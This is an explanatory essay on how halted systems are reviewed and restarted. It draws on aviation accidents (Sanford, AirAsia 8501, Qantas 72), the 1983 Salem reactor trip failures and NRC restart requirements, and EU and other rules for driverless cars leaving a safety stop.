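After landing, he left the breaker out and wrote a report of the fault. He put the binder with the report on the throttle quadrant, where the next crew was almost certain to see it, gave a copy to the director of maintenance, and told the technician responsible for the aircraft. The director of maintenance, the chief pilot and the head of the aviation division discussed the problem that day, but nobody examined the aircraft. The chief pilot later said the director of maintenance had told him that it would be okay and that he should tell the next day's safety pilot "not to turn it on".

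US rules allowed such an aircraft to fly with broken equipment it did not need, but only if somebody had removed the equipment, or deactivated it and labelled it inoperative. A qualified pilot or mechanic also had to decide that it was not a hazard. For the radar, this meant examining the system, putting a notice in the cockpit and fitting the breaker with a collar to keep it from being pushed in. Nobody did any of this, and the NTSB concluded that the rules did not permit the flight.

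The next morning, two pilots took the aircraft on a personal flight. The pilot in command, a doctor who worked for NASCAR, had 276 hours of flying experience, so a company pilot with more than 10,000 hours came along as safety pilot. The safety pilot had heard about the radar by telephone the night before and from the technician that morning, and had dismissed it as unimportant both times. The engine-start checklist included the item "Circuit Breakers—IN".

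The aircraft took off at about 8:22. Shortly before 8:33, the safety pilot reported smoke in the cockpit and asked to land at Sanford. His last transmission broke off mid-sentence less than half a minute later. At about 8:35, the aircraft crashed into a residential area, killing both pilots and three people on the ground and seriously injuring four others.

#### What the investigators could establish

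The NTSB considers it likely that one of the pilots pushed the radar's breaker in, either out of routine or because of the checklist, and that this led to the fire. The evidence is circumstantial. The aircraft had flown for more than an hour without trouble while the breaker was out, but the next day the pilots reported smoke after about ten minutes. The heat was most intense above the left-hand instruments, where some of the radar's wiring ran, and investigators found no other likely source of fire.

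However, the impact and post-crash fire destroyed so much of the cockpit that investigators could not physically confirm the reset, or tell which pilot had pushed the breaker in or when. The NTSB also could not conclusively determine where the in-flight fire began. It therefore based its finding of probable cause on decisions that are not in doubt. NASCAR's staff released an aircraft with a known, unresolved fault, and the pilots agreed to fly it.

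If the reset did happen, the latch failed because a breaker pulled for a good reason looks just like one that somebody forgot to push in, and the checklist required every crew to push them all in. The checklist turned a latched halt into one that would end at the next engine start. A collar would have physically blocked the reset, and a notice would have explained why the breaker was out.

The instruction not to turn the radar on also restricted the wrong control, the radar's switch instead of its circuit breaker. Pushing the breaker in restores power to the wiring that leads to the radar, even if the switch is off. If the fault was in that wiring, resetting the breaker could have started the fire even if the pilot obeyed the instruction.

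The pilots also had nothing to gain from the reset, since they did not need weather radar on a short flight in clear weather. In the earlier comparison between *p* × *H* and *W*, the loss from waiting (*W*) was practically zero, so even a very small chance of fire outweighed it.

### The rule in Advisory Circular 120-80

The FAA already had a stricter rule when the accident happened. Evans traces it to a bulletin of August 2000, which the FAA published after the Air Line Pilots Association had complained that airlines treated tripped breakers differently. The FAA's *In-Flight Fires* (2004), the first edition of Advisory Circular 120-80, repeated it. Under this rule, a crew should not reset a tripped breaker in flight unless

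- the approved operating manual contains an explicit procedure for doing so, or
- the captain judges that the reset is necessary to complete the flight safely.

The FAA's current edition, 120-80B, dates from 16 March 2023 and replaced one from December 2014. Both later editions tightened the exception by requiring the captain to judge the reset "absolutely necessary". The circular also advises crews to record the event in the maintenance log, which gives mechanics a better chance of finding the fault. Its guidance is not legally binding.

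The captain's exception applies even without evidence that the fault has gone. A captain flying in cloud who has lost a vital instrument may have to accept some risk of fire because flying without the instrument is more dangerous. The same breaker can therefore be essential on one flight and not on the next. According to the FAA's *Fire Hazard in Resetting Circuit Breakers* (2009), a small aircraft approved only for daytime flight in good visibility may have no essential function that needs electrical power. In such an aircraft, the exception would hardly ever apply.

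Many private pilots had not adopted the rule by 2007. The circular dealt mainly with airliners, and the manuals of small aircraft, including the Cessna 310R's, still recommended one reset. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) asked the FAA to alert these pilots and to make manufacturers state which breakers a pilot may reset. The European Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Resetting Tripped Circuit Breakers* (2009) gave similar advice. Boeing's *Resetting of Circuit Breakers* sets out the company's policy for its airliners.

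| Guidance | Reset in flight | Reset on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| FAA circular, 2023 | Only under an explicit procedure, or if the captain judges it absolutely necessary | As the operator's own written procedures allow |
| FAA bulletin for small aircraft, 2009 | Essential breakers once, after at least a minute, if no smoke or burning smell remains and the flight needs the system; other breakers never | Not before exploring why the breaker tripped, unless the maintenance manual says otherwise |
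| EASA bulletin, 2009 | Once, if necessary for continued safe flight and landing | Together with maintenance technicians, once the cause is known |
| Boeing policy | Fuel pump breakers never; others once, after about two minutes, if the trip seriously affects safety | After maintenance staff have found it safe |

Three of these four policies expressly allow one reset at most, and only in exceptional cases. Boeing's policy does not allow this exception for fuel pumps. Evans explains that arcing in their circuits could ignite fuel or fuel vapour.

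Limiting the number of resets is useful because pilots under pressure may keep trying. EASA describes a pilot who reset the landing gear circuit breaker six times in June 2007. The gear jammed partly extended, and the nose gear collapsed on landing.

The circular's rule on resets covers only breakers that have tripped, but at Sanford a pilot had pulled the breaker out. The FAA's 2009 bulletin closes this gap for small aircraft by replacing the checklist item. Under the new item, pilots check the breakers and do not reset any that is out if there is a related fault.

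### AirAsia flight 8501

Crews sometimes pull a breaker that has not tripped and push it back in, because interrupting the power restarts the computer it powers. Boeing advises against this for two reasons that also apply to halts in general. Several systems may share a breaker, so pulling it can disable working systems along with the faulty one. Crews who get used to clearing faults this way may also stop recording them, so engineers never find the cause.

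The crash of Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 involved an unresolved recurring fault and a power interruption with wide effects. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, had a cracked solder joint in its *rudder travel limiter*, which restricts how far the rudder can move. Such cracks tend to cause intermittent faults. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rudder problem cited in air crash* (2015), maintenance records showed 23 problems with the system in a year, nine of them in December 2014.

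The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a reset on the ground three days before the crash. After a warning about the limiter appeared, an engineer reset the breakers of the two *flight augmentation computers*, which control the limiter among other things. This seemed to solve the problem. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the warning came back, and the engineer replied that he could whenever the instruction to reset appeared on the aircraft's warning display.

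The warning soon returned. Neither the procedure on the display nor another breaker reset cleared it, so the engineer replaced one of the computers. The aircraft then flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without further problems, although the cracked joint had not been repaired.

#### Four faults in 15 minutes

On 28 December, the same captain was flying from Surabaya to Singapore with 161 other people on board. The limiter failed four times in about 15 minutes. After each of the first three failures, the pilots followed the procedure on the display and used the pushbuttons to switch the two computers off and on, one after the other. Each time the limiter worked again, but the fault returned after about eight minutes, then after about four, then after two.

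The pilots responded differently to the fourth failure. The flight data recorder showed that the first computer lost power and that both were out of action 17 seconds later. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to Alternate Law, a mode without several of the protections that normally keep the aircraft within safe limits. The rudder moved two degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled to a bank of 54 degrees.

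Nobody moved a control stick for nine seconds. The co-pilot then mostly pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

KNKT inferred the cause of the power loss from the recorded data, which resembled the data from 25 December, when somebody had pulled the same computers' breakers on the ground. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* notes that such a reset was outside the recommended procedures. The power loss did not make the crash inevitable. KNKT also lists the pilots' subsequent handling of the aircraft as a contributing factor, and the captain had not been trained on the A320 to recover from this kind of upset.

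#### What a reset rule should have specified

The limiter's failure was much less dangerous than the attempt to clear it. The autopilot kept flying the aircraft for more than a minute after the fourth failure, and disconnected only when both computers were out. Interrupting power to both computers, a routine step in finding a fault when the aircraft was on the ground, removed functions that the pilots were relying on in flight. A rule for clearing a fault therefore has to specify what else the reset will switch off.

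The rule also has to specify the reset method. On 25 December, the captain asked about the reset he had just seen the engineer perform with the circuit breakers. The engineer replied that the captain could perform any reset instructed on the display, which on the accident flight meant using the pushbuttons. The captain could easily have taken this as permission for both methods.

Each successful reset also made the problem look less serious than it was. The limiter worked again and the warning disappeared, so a counter that returned to zero after each success would never have passed one. KNKT found that the airline's analysis of its maintenance data had not resolved the repeated faults, even as the intervals between them shortened. A limit of, say, three resets in 30 days, counted across all flights, would have grounded the aircraft well before the end of December.

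Finally, pilots need to be told what to do once they have used all the permitted resets. If the procedure only repeats the step that has just failed three times, a crew may look for a more powerful reset. The procedure could tell them to leave the limiter off, fly within any restrictions this requires and report the fault after landing.

### Qantas flight 72

Flight computers also clear faults by themselves, often within seconds. On 7 October 2008, this went wrong on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft had three *air data inertial reference units*, which supplied data on its speed, altitude, movement and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers may push the nose down to reduce it.

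The computers compared the three readings of the angle of attack. They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. If either of these two differed significantly from the other readings, the computers used a stored value instead of the current ones for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current data.

In a simplified example, the true angle is 2 degrees and one reading briefly jumps to 50. The computers hold the stored value of 2 for 1.2 seconds, by which time the reading has returned to 2 and they safely accept it. But if the reading jumps to 50 again just as the 1.2 seconds run out, the computers accept the wrong value.

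At 12:40 local time, unit 1 started sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter, and the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the plunge threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker plunge followed less than three minutes later. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed there.

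#### A waiting time is not a check

The filter worked like a very short self-clearing halt. The computers stopped using a suspect source, waited, and then used it again without confirming that its current reading was sound. A safer filter would use the source again only if its reading agreed with the other two when the wait ended and had agreed for some time before that.

Restarting the clock at every new spike would meet this requirement, but with a spike every second, the computers could keep using the same stored value for minutes while the true angle changed. The filter therefore also needs a limit on the number of spikes from each unit. Once a unit exceeds it, the computers should ignore that unit for the rest of the flight and rely on the other two.

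Unit 1 also marked its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but it sent the false angle of attack as valid. The computers could have used the invalid inertial data as a warning. Under a stricter rule, they would treat it as a sign of an integrity fault in the whole unit and reject everything the unit sends. However, the aircraft would then lose good air data whenever only the inertial part had failed.

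Between the two plunges, the pilots followed an instruction on the warning display to switch one of the flight control computers off and on. That computer was receiving bad data from unit 1, and the restart did not stop unit 1 from producing it. The computer's fault message returned after the second plunge.

#### A normal restart as false reassurance

Once unit 1 began to fail, it kept failing until someone switched it off. It worked normally after a power cycle. Its built-in tests could not detect this kind of fault in the air data because they were not designed to. A passed test and a normal restart therefore provided no evidence that the unit was sound.

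The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. Investigators never found the trigger, but they suspected a rare event, possibly a high-energy particle from the atmosphere, acting on slightly susceptible hardware. If so, the event may have been transient, but restarting the unit did not remove the hardware's weakness.

The designers had reason to trust the filter, which the ATSB calls generally very effective. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the filter's weakness led to a plunge, a rate within the limit that certification rules allowed for an event of this severity. Reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development missed the problem because they did not fully cover the effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

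Airbus was able to fix the filter without knowing what triggered the fault. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), the redesigned filter prevents wrong data from any single unit from affecting the calculation. The manufacturer of the units also committed to improving their built-in tests to make them more likely to detect the fault if it recurred.

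## Human review before restart: what it must establish

A person reviewing a halt can miss a fault, just as an automatic check can. In February 1983, staff at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown equipment had failed. The equipment failed again three days after the first failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then set out what a review must establish before a reactor restarts.

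### The failures of 22 and 25 February

In a reactor of Salem's type, electric power holds the control rods above the core. Cutting the power drops the rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a *reactor trip* or *scram*. At Salem, the power ran through two circuit breakers, and the reactor tripped if either one opened.

*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) presents the NRC staff's findings. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an *undervoltage attachment* (a latch that releases when its voltage disappears) and a *shunt trip*. The automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch in the control room operated both devices. Operators could therefore trip the reactor by hand even if both undervoltage attachments stuck.

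On 22 February, during a startup, Unit 1 lost part of its electrical supply, and with it the system that controlled water flow to the steam generators. The water level fell, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. At about the same time, the level fell far enough for the protection system to send an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip shut down the reactor about three seconds later.

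On 25 February, during another startup, the water level again fell too low and both breakers again failed to open. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). Although this delay was longer than the earlier one, they took about 30 minutes to recognise that the automatic protection had failed. Nobody was hurt and no equipment was damaged.

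### Why nobody noticed the first failure

NRC inspectors arrived on 26 February. Their questions led the plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas Company (PSE&G), to look again at the records from 22 February, which showed that both breakers had failed then too.

The failure was easy to miss because the reactor had shut down anyway. PSE&G's *Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983) describes the manual trip as "almost coincident" with the automatic signal. To find the failure, a reviewer had to check which signal had opened the breakers as well as whether the reactor had stopped.

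The plant computer's *sequence of events* printout, a timed list of signals and equipment movements, contained the evidence to answer this. A working breaker opens within a fraction of a second, so a delay of about three seconds after the automatic signal would have revealed the failure. But the staff who reviewed trips did not know the printout well enough to interpret the timing of its entries.

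The control room also had a *first-out panel*, a set of alarm lights that shows which condition first triggered a trip signal. On 22 February, the operators cleared the panel without noting what it showed. The panel would have shown that the automatic system had signaled a trip. That could not have proved that the breakers had failed, but it could have led somebody to ask why they had not responded.

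PSE&G reviewed trips before restarting its reactors, but it was still writing a formal procedure for these reviews. No written rule yet required reviewers to check the printout against what the protective equipment should have done.

### The NRC's requirement

The NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (Generic Letter 83-28) on 8 July 1983 to every company that operated a reactor or had applied to build or run one. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which a reactor fails to shut down automatically. The letter called for procedures and data collection to ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, are "fully understood prior to plant restart".

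The letter did not prescribe one procedure for every plant. It gave operating companies 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied and what they planned to improve. The NRC's staff then drew up guidelines from the best features of the replies. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists four conditions for restart:

- The reviewers have determined the root cause and the sequence of events.
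- The plant has taken short-term action to correct the cause.
- The reviewers have analysed the response of the major safety systems and found it within specified limits.
- The review has not revealed a new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs much more often than expected.

If the plant does not meet all four, a separate committee with suitable authority and experience has to assess the event.

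Salem's staff missed the condition on safety systems in their first review. They could have explained the loss of electrical supply and the fall in water level perfectly and still restarted a reactor that could not trip automatically.

#### The procedure at Salem

The NRC accepted a new procedure at Salem, which worked as follows:

1. Two senior members of the shift staff conduct the review and question the people involved. One of them must have the qualifications of a *shift technical advisor*, whose job is to analyse how the plant behaves.
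2. They record the plant's condition before the trip, who was on duty, what work was under way and which major equipment was out of service.
3. They establish what caused the trip and whether it was manual or automatic.
4. They attach the sequence-of-events printout, other alarm printouts and charts from the control-room recorders.
5. They check whether the first-out panel agrees with the printout, and list any unexpected alarms and any expected alarms that did not appear.
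6. A supervisor from the instrument and controls department, who understands how quickly the equipment should respond, also examines the printout.
7. The reviewers list the corrective action needed before startup.

The operations manager may then authorise the restart only if the cause is clear and all equipment worked as designed. If the cause is unclear, or anybody questions how the equipment performed, the plant must investigate. Its operations review committee examines the results and advises the general manager, who decides.

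NRC staff asked why the general manager, who was responsible for the whole plant, did not decide every case. PSE&G replied that the general manager or a deputy would always know the circumstances and could overrule the operations manager. The staff accepted this but were less satisfied with the reviewers' training. They asked for the instrument specialist in step 6 because a short course on the February printouts would not prepare shift staff to interpret other printouts.

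The committee also reviews trips with a clear cause, but may do so after the restart. A separate department reviews every trip to find ways to prevent another, and the plant keeps the original report on file.

### A review for other systems

Salem's procedure and the NRC's guidelines suggest five steps for reviewing a latched halt in almost any system:

1. Preserve the evidence before anybody resets, repairs or cleans anything.
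2. Compare what the protective equipment did with what it should have done.
3. State the cause and the evidence for it.
4. Test the repair.
5. Name the person who may release the halt.

#### Preserving the evidence

Work on the undervoltage attachments after the failure on 25 February destroyed much of the evidence. According to NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), all but one of the failed attachments were lubricated soon afterwards, and the failure could not then be reproduced. The remaining attachment was damaged before the NRC's consultants could inspect it. PSE&G's laboratory tested an attachment with visible wear and dirt, and it released every time. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, could not rule out excessive friction because lubrication and handling would have hidden it.

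On a factory machine, preserving the evidence could mean photographing the guards and switches, copying the controller's fault log and labelling any part before removing it. In software, it means saving the logs and memory before restarting the program. If somebody is in danger, rescuing them comes first, and the rescuers should note what they moved.

#### Comparing expected and actual behaviour

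Reviewers should write down the expected behaviour from the design documents before they look at what happened, so that the outcome does not influence their expectations. For 22 February, the comparison would have looked like this:

| Question | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Did the protection system call for a trip? | Yes, when the water level fell too low | Yes |
| Did the breakers open on the automatic signal? | Yes, within a fraction of a second | No |
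| Did the manual trip work? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the reactor shut down? | Yes | Yes |

A single disagreement is enough to keep the halt latched, even if the final outcome was correct.

A comparison can also reveal a fault that has not yet caused a failure. PSE&G measured the force needed to lift the bar that opens each breaker. Some bars needed up to 44 ounces, above Westinghouse's limit of 31. The breakers still opened quickly enough, so they would have passed a test that measured only speed. PSE&G traced the extra force to brackets for a device that these breakers did not use. Once it removed the brackets, every breaker met the limit.

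#### Stating the cause

The NRC's staff never found a single proven cause. They listed dust, lack of lubrication, wear, too frequent operation and damage to the latch surfaces. They judged that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance, and considered the cause "sufficiently identified for restart". A later summary, NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant*, attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

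That is a lower standard than "fully understood", which the generic letter set three months later. It was still defensible because PSE&G had introduced regular lubrication and replaced the old attachments, so wear and dirt on them no longer mattered. Requiring one proven cause could have kept the reactor shut indefinitely, because the evidence that might have identified it was gone.

Reviewers can use a similar standard when a full explanation is impossible. They should either state one cause with evidence for it, or list every cause that remains plausible and show that the repair deals with each. A finding of "probably a loose connection" does neither. If reviewers cannot do either, they should treat the cause as not found and pass the decision to a higher level, as in Salem's procedure.

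#### Testing the repair

The undervoltage attachments had already failed after one repair. A breaker on Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, failed in a test in August 1982, and one failed to open during an actual trip in January 1983. PSE&G blamed dirt and corrosion for the January failure. Staff then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the attachment on that breaker and those on Unit 1 while a Westinghouse representative supervised. Unit 1's breakers worked on 20 February, but both failed two days later.

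One success is therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked. Before the restart, Westinghouse tested each new attachment 25 times, and PSE&G tested it ten more times on its breaker. An attachment that failed one time in ten would pass ten tests about 35% of the time, but would pass all 35 only about 2.5% of the time. These figures assume that one test does not affect the next, but moving a sticky latch may loosen it, so tests in quick succession can give false confidence. PSE&G left 30 minutes between its ten tests, as the NRC's staff had recommended.

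The rule for failed tests also matters. An early version of PSE&G's test programme allowed more tests on an attachment that had failed. The NRC's consultants rejected this "no matter how many successful operations follow", because even one failure cast doubt on the mechanism. The final procedure rejected any attachment that failed once.

A test must also exercise the part that failed. Before the accidents, PSE&G operated the breakers every week through the shunt trip, but tested each one through the undervoltage attachment only once every two months. The weekly tests could therefore succeed while the attachment was sticking, and the frequent operation may have added to its wear. Before the restart, PSE&G also tested the whole chain from signal to breaker by sending a signal through the protection system and timing the breakers.

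None of these tests could show how a new attachment would behave after years of use. PSE&G therefore agreed to test the breakers before each startup, unless it had done so in the previous 24 hours, and to keep testing them monthly. It also planned a 2,000-operation bench test to learn how often to replace the parts.

#### Naming who releases the halt

If no specific person has to authorise a restart, everyone can assume that someone else has checked, and the fault may go unexamined, as it did before the flight to Sanford. The owner should name the person who decides whether to restart, a deputy, and the person who takes over when the cause is unclear.

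The named person also needs the authority to refuse the restart. The NRC's guidelines give the review's leader authority to obtain all the people and data needed. A second reviewer, with engineering training, must agree to the restart. If either reviewer objects, the reactor stays shut down until the committee has reviewed the trip.

Making the approval part of the startup instructions makes it harder to skip. *GP-2 Normal Plant Startup*, Philadelphia Electric Company's procedure for the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, requires staff to obtain approval from the station superintendent or an alternate and attach it to the front of the procedure. The company's *GP-18 Scram Review Procedure* also applies when control rods should have moved in but did not. Requiring review only after a successful automatic stop would miss the most serious failures.

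### Acknowledging an alarm and releasing a halt

An operator who acknowledges an alarm confirms having seen it. This should not release the halt, because seeing an alarm does not establish what caused it. Control panels often put several such actions close together, and designers should give each one a separate effect:

| Action | What it changes | What it must leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Stops the sound | The warning light, the record and the halt |
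| Acknowledge | Records that a person has seen the alarm | The record of the cause and the halt |
| Clear the display | Turns off the light, once the system has saved the cause | The saved record and the halt |
| Release the halt | Cancels the stop command after the review | The saved record |

At Salem, a single knee-operated switch both silenced and acknowledged alarms, so an operator who only wanted to stop the noise also acknowledged an alarm, perhaps without reading it. The NRC told PSE&G to reconsider this arrangement, though its staff did not blame the switch for the information lost on 22 February.

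Displays also have to show reviewers both whether a trigger occurred and whether it is still present. At Salem, the lights on the first-out panel stayed on after a trip condition had passed, while the indicators on another panel went out by themselves when it cleared. If the only display clears itself, reviewers may find every light off and conclude that nothing happened.

### How reviews become a formality

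A review can formally complete every step and still establish nothing if the reviewers are in a hurry, no longer believe the alarms, lack the necessary records, or rely on the equipment that failed.

#### Time pressure

A stopped system costs money or delays people who need it, so reviewers have a reason to finish quickly. Salem's Unit 1 was starting up again within three days of its first failure, although this does not show that anybody rushed the review. The Therac-25 clinic in Hamilton returned its machine to service on the day of the overdose. The pressure is worse when there are too few reviewers to handle the requests, as can happen with fleets of driverless vehicles.

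The halt should therefore last until the review is complete, with no deadline after which the system restarts. A second reviewer who can block the restart also helps, especially if that person is not responsible for output. Owners can safely save time by sorting trips, as Salem did when it let the operations manager clear the well-understood ones for restart. The committee then has more time for trips nobody can explain.

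#### Many false alarms

Salem's operators doubted the first-out panel because of faults on neighbouring panels and an earlier problem with one of its own alarms. They usually checked an alarm against other instruments before acting on it, which delayed the manual trip on 25 February. The control room also had more than 12 different alarm sounds, although the recommended maximum was nine, so operators could not easily tell which panel had sounded.

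After the accidents, PSE&G had to specify which indications were reliable enough to act on immediately. It chose an alarm on the first-out panel together with matching indicators on the other panel. Its new instructions told operators to trip the reactor whenever they saw both, without first assessing the rest of the plant.

The owner should treat each false alarm as a fault to repair. If 99 of every 100 halts are false alarms, a reviewer who releases every halt without looking will be right 99% of the time and miss every real fault. The owner can detect reviewers who do this by occasionally giving them the records of a known fault and checking whether they refuse to release the halt. This exercise must not be able to restart the actual system.

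#### Missing data

When operators clear an alarm panel or mechanics lubricate a failed part, later reviewers can no longer tell what happened. They may choose the most familiar explanation or conclude that the equipment works because it passed a new test.

The best way to protect the records is to save them automatically and block the reset until the system has saved them. If the recorder fails or somebody has already disturbed the evidence, this should be recorded on the review form. The reviewers should then treat the missing record as an unanswered question, which sends the decision to the higher level. If missing data made release easier, staff under pressure would have less reason to preserve it.

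#### Relying on the faulty system

A reviewer who uses only the faulty system's own displays may repeat its mistake, as the Therac-25's operators did. A dark indicator can also mislead, because one whose bulbs have all failed looks the same as one that is off because all is well. During their visit to Salem, NRC staff saw at least ten indicators that appeared to have burned-out bulbs. PSE&G's operators had to test the bulbs every shift.

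Reviewers therefore need at least one source of evidence that the fault could not have affected, such as a separate recorder or a direct measurement. They may also need somebody from outside the group that runs the system. Dircks found that PSE&G had responded to problems that outside organisations identified, but had been less active in finding and correcting problems itself. PSE&G had the February records for four days before the NRC's questions prompted it to reread them.

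## Driverless vehicles: leaving a safety stop

Unlike the Salem reactor, which could stay shut down for as long as the review took, a driverless car that stops itself may be standing in moving traffic. The person who decides whether it can drive on is often far away, watching the street through the car's cameras. A wrong restart or an unnecessary hold can therefore put people in danger. Both have happened in San Francisco, where a robotaxi drove off with a pedestrian beneath it in October 2023, and robotaxis blocked streets in December 2025 while they waited for remote staff to reply.

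### Why the stopped state may not be safe

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over, to reach the minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash". The definition sets no limit on the remaining risk. The regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, but on some roads every possible place is dangerous.

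If a car stops in the middle lane of a motorway where traffic moves at 120 kilometres per hour, drivers who first see it from 150 metres away have 4.5 seconds to brake or change lanes. On a city street with traffic at 40 kilometres per hour, the same distance would give them 13.5 seconds. The car may have the same fault and pass the same self-checks in both places, but on the motorway it cannot safely wait for a long review.

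One remedy is to set a minimum standard for where a car may stop. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pressed for four years to add one to SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for remote help, arguably belongs in level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over. Level 4 systems must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

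*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 public incidents from 2022 to 2026, many involving a badly placed stop. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In 2024 several cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance.

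In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had no headlights on at night. When the officer walked away, the car wrongly restarted, moving forward briefly before stopping again with its hazard lights on.

These cases come from news reports, hearings and official filings, which record the stops that caused trouble. They therefore cannot show how often a stop goes wrong or how many crashes stopping has prevented.

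### What must happen before the car drives on

Under the EU regulation, a car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks "or/and" an operator, on board or remote, confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. A self-check alone is therefore enough, so the EU allows these halts to clear themselves.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but left that wording unchanged. It added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres per hour. If a brief positioning error makes such a car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. If misuse or damage has stopped it, a driver may switch it to manual mode and drive it away.

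According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, the international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires a human to interact with the system before operation resumes. They also describe the German and Swiss rules, under which a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the stationary car proposes and accepts one. In Germany, the operator must suggest an alternative if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may move the car away if the automated system cannot.

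| Rule | Who or what confirms | What the confirmation covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most stops | Self-checks, an operator or both | The cause of the manoeuvre has gone |
| EU, after a traffic accident | Self-checks, an operator or both | The vehicle is in a safe operational state |
| ISO 23793-1:2024 | Always a person | Human interaction with the system |
| Germany and Switzerland | A remote operator | The proposed manoeuvre is acceptable |

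These rules are compatible, since a car that waits for a person can also meet the EU's requirement. But a remote worker who presses "continue" without looking at the cameras has still interacted with the system, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed "P".

The EU's wording does not distinguish a stop for fog from a stop caused by a failure of the self-check software, so a manufacturer has to separate the two cases in its own design.

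The EU's main rule on leaving the stopped state also covers only the cause of the stop, not new dangers that may have appeared since. Suppose a car pulls over in heavy rain and a child sits down against its rear bumper to shelter. When the rain ends, the cause of the stop is gone, but the car still must not reverse. Its general duty to avoid people applies here.

#### Moving without resuming the trip

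A stopped car may need to move before anyone has repaired it. The EU regulation lets an operator ask the automated system to move the car to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, using whatever performance it has left. A remote operator may do this only if it is safe, and must not drive the car; the system still steers and brakes.

This exception is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the main rule. A car moving with its "remaining performance" probably still has the fault that stopped it, yet the regulation allows it to leave the minimal risk condition only when the cause has gone. A clearer rule would require evidence that moving to a safer place is less dangerous than staying, and evidence that the fault has gone before the car resumes its trip.

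The regulation's recording requirements have a similar gap. The car must record when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, when it reaches the stopped state, and any requests it exchanges with a remote operator. The list has no separate entry for leaving the stopped state or for the result of the self-check that permitted it, though an investigator looking into a wrong restart would want both.

### Deciding whether to move a stopped car

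Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons why a car might perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, using outside sources and their own experience. They do not claim that the list is complete. It has three groups:

- *Driving failures under conditions the car was designed for*. These include accidents, hardware and software faults, loss of the internal power supply, interrupted radio links, flash ice, fog banks and objects on the road.
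- *Reaching the limits of those conditions*. For example, the car may leave its permitted area without a driver taking over, or its sensors may stop providing reliable information.
- *Causes that the designers did not expect or consider*. These include passengers behaving wrongly and combinations of events that nobody imagined.

One restart rule cannot fit every stop on the list. A brief radio interruption may be a simple availability fault, while an internal software error is an integrity fault. An accident can damage the car and leave an injured person beside it, so somebody has to check both.

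The researchers drew *scenario trees* for five of the causes to work out what an operator might have to do. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions about the car and the operator until it reaches an outcome. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants, not from operating data. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees don't show how often each outcome might happen.

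In most of the cases, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond what it was designed to do, which raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many of the possible sequences of events ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The remote operator would then have to take responsibility for a faulty car while it was moving.

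Kröger and Brettin found no detailed instructions for leaving a safety stop in EU, German, Swiss or US rules, or in the main safety standards. The EU leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual. None of these rules or standards specifies what should happen when the cause remains and someone has to remove the car, or when the car has lost only a backup, such as a redundant power supply. Kröger and Brettin limited their analysis to private cars and note that fleets raise further problems, such as finding room on the shoulder for several stopped vehicles.

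#### The car in the motorway lane

When a fault stops a car in a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin recommend that the operator check whether it can still drive to the hard shoulder. They say the attempt could make things worse if the operator loses the connection halfway, the faulty car swerves into a faster lane, or its movement confuses drivers who expect a stationary car to stay where it is.

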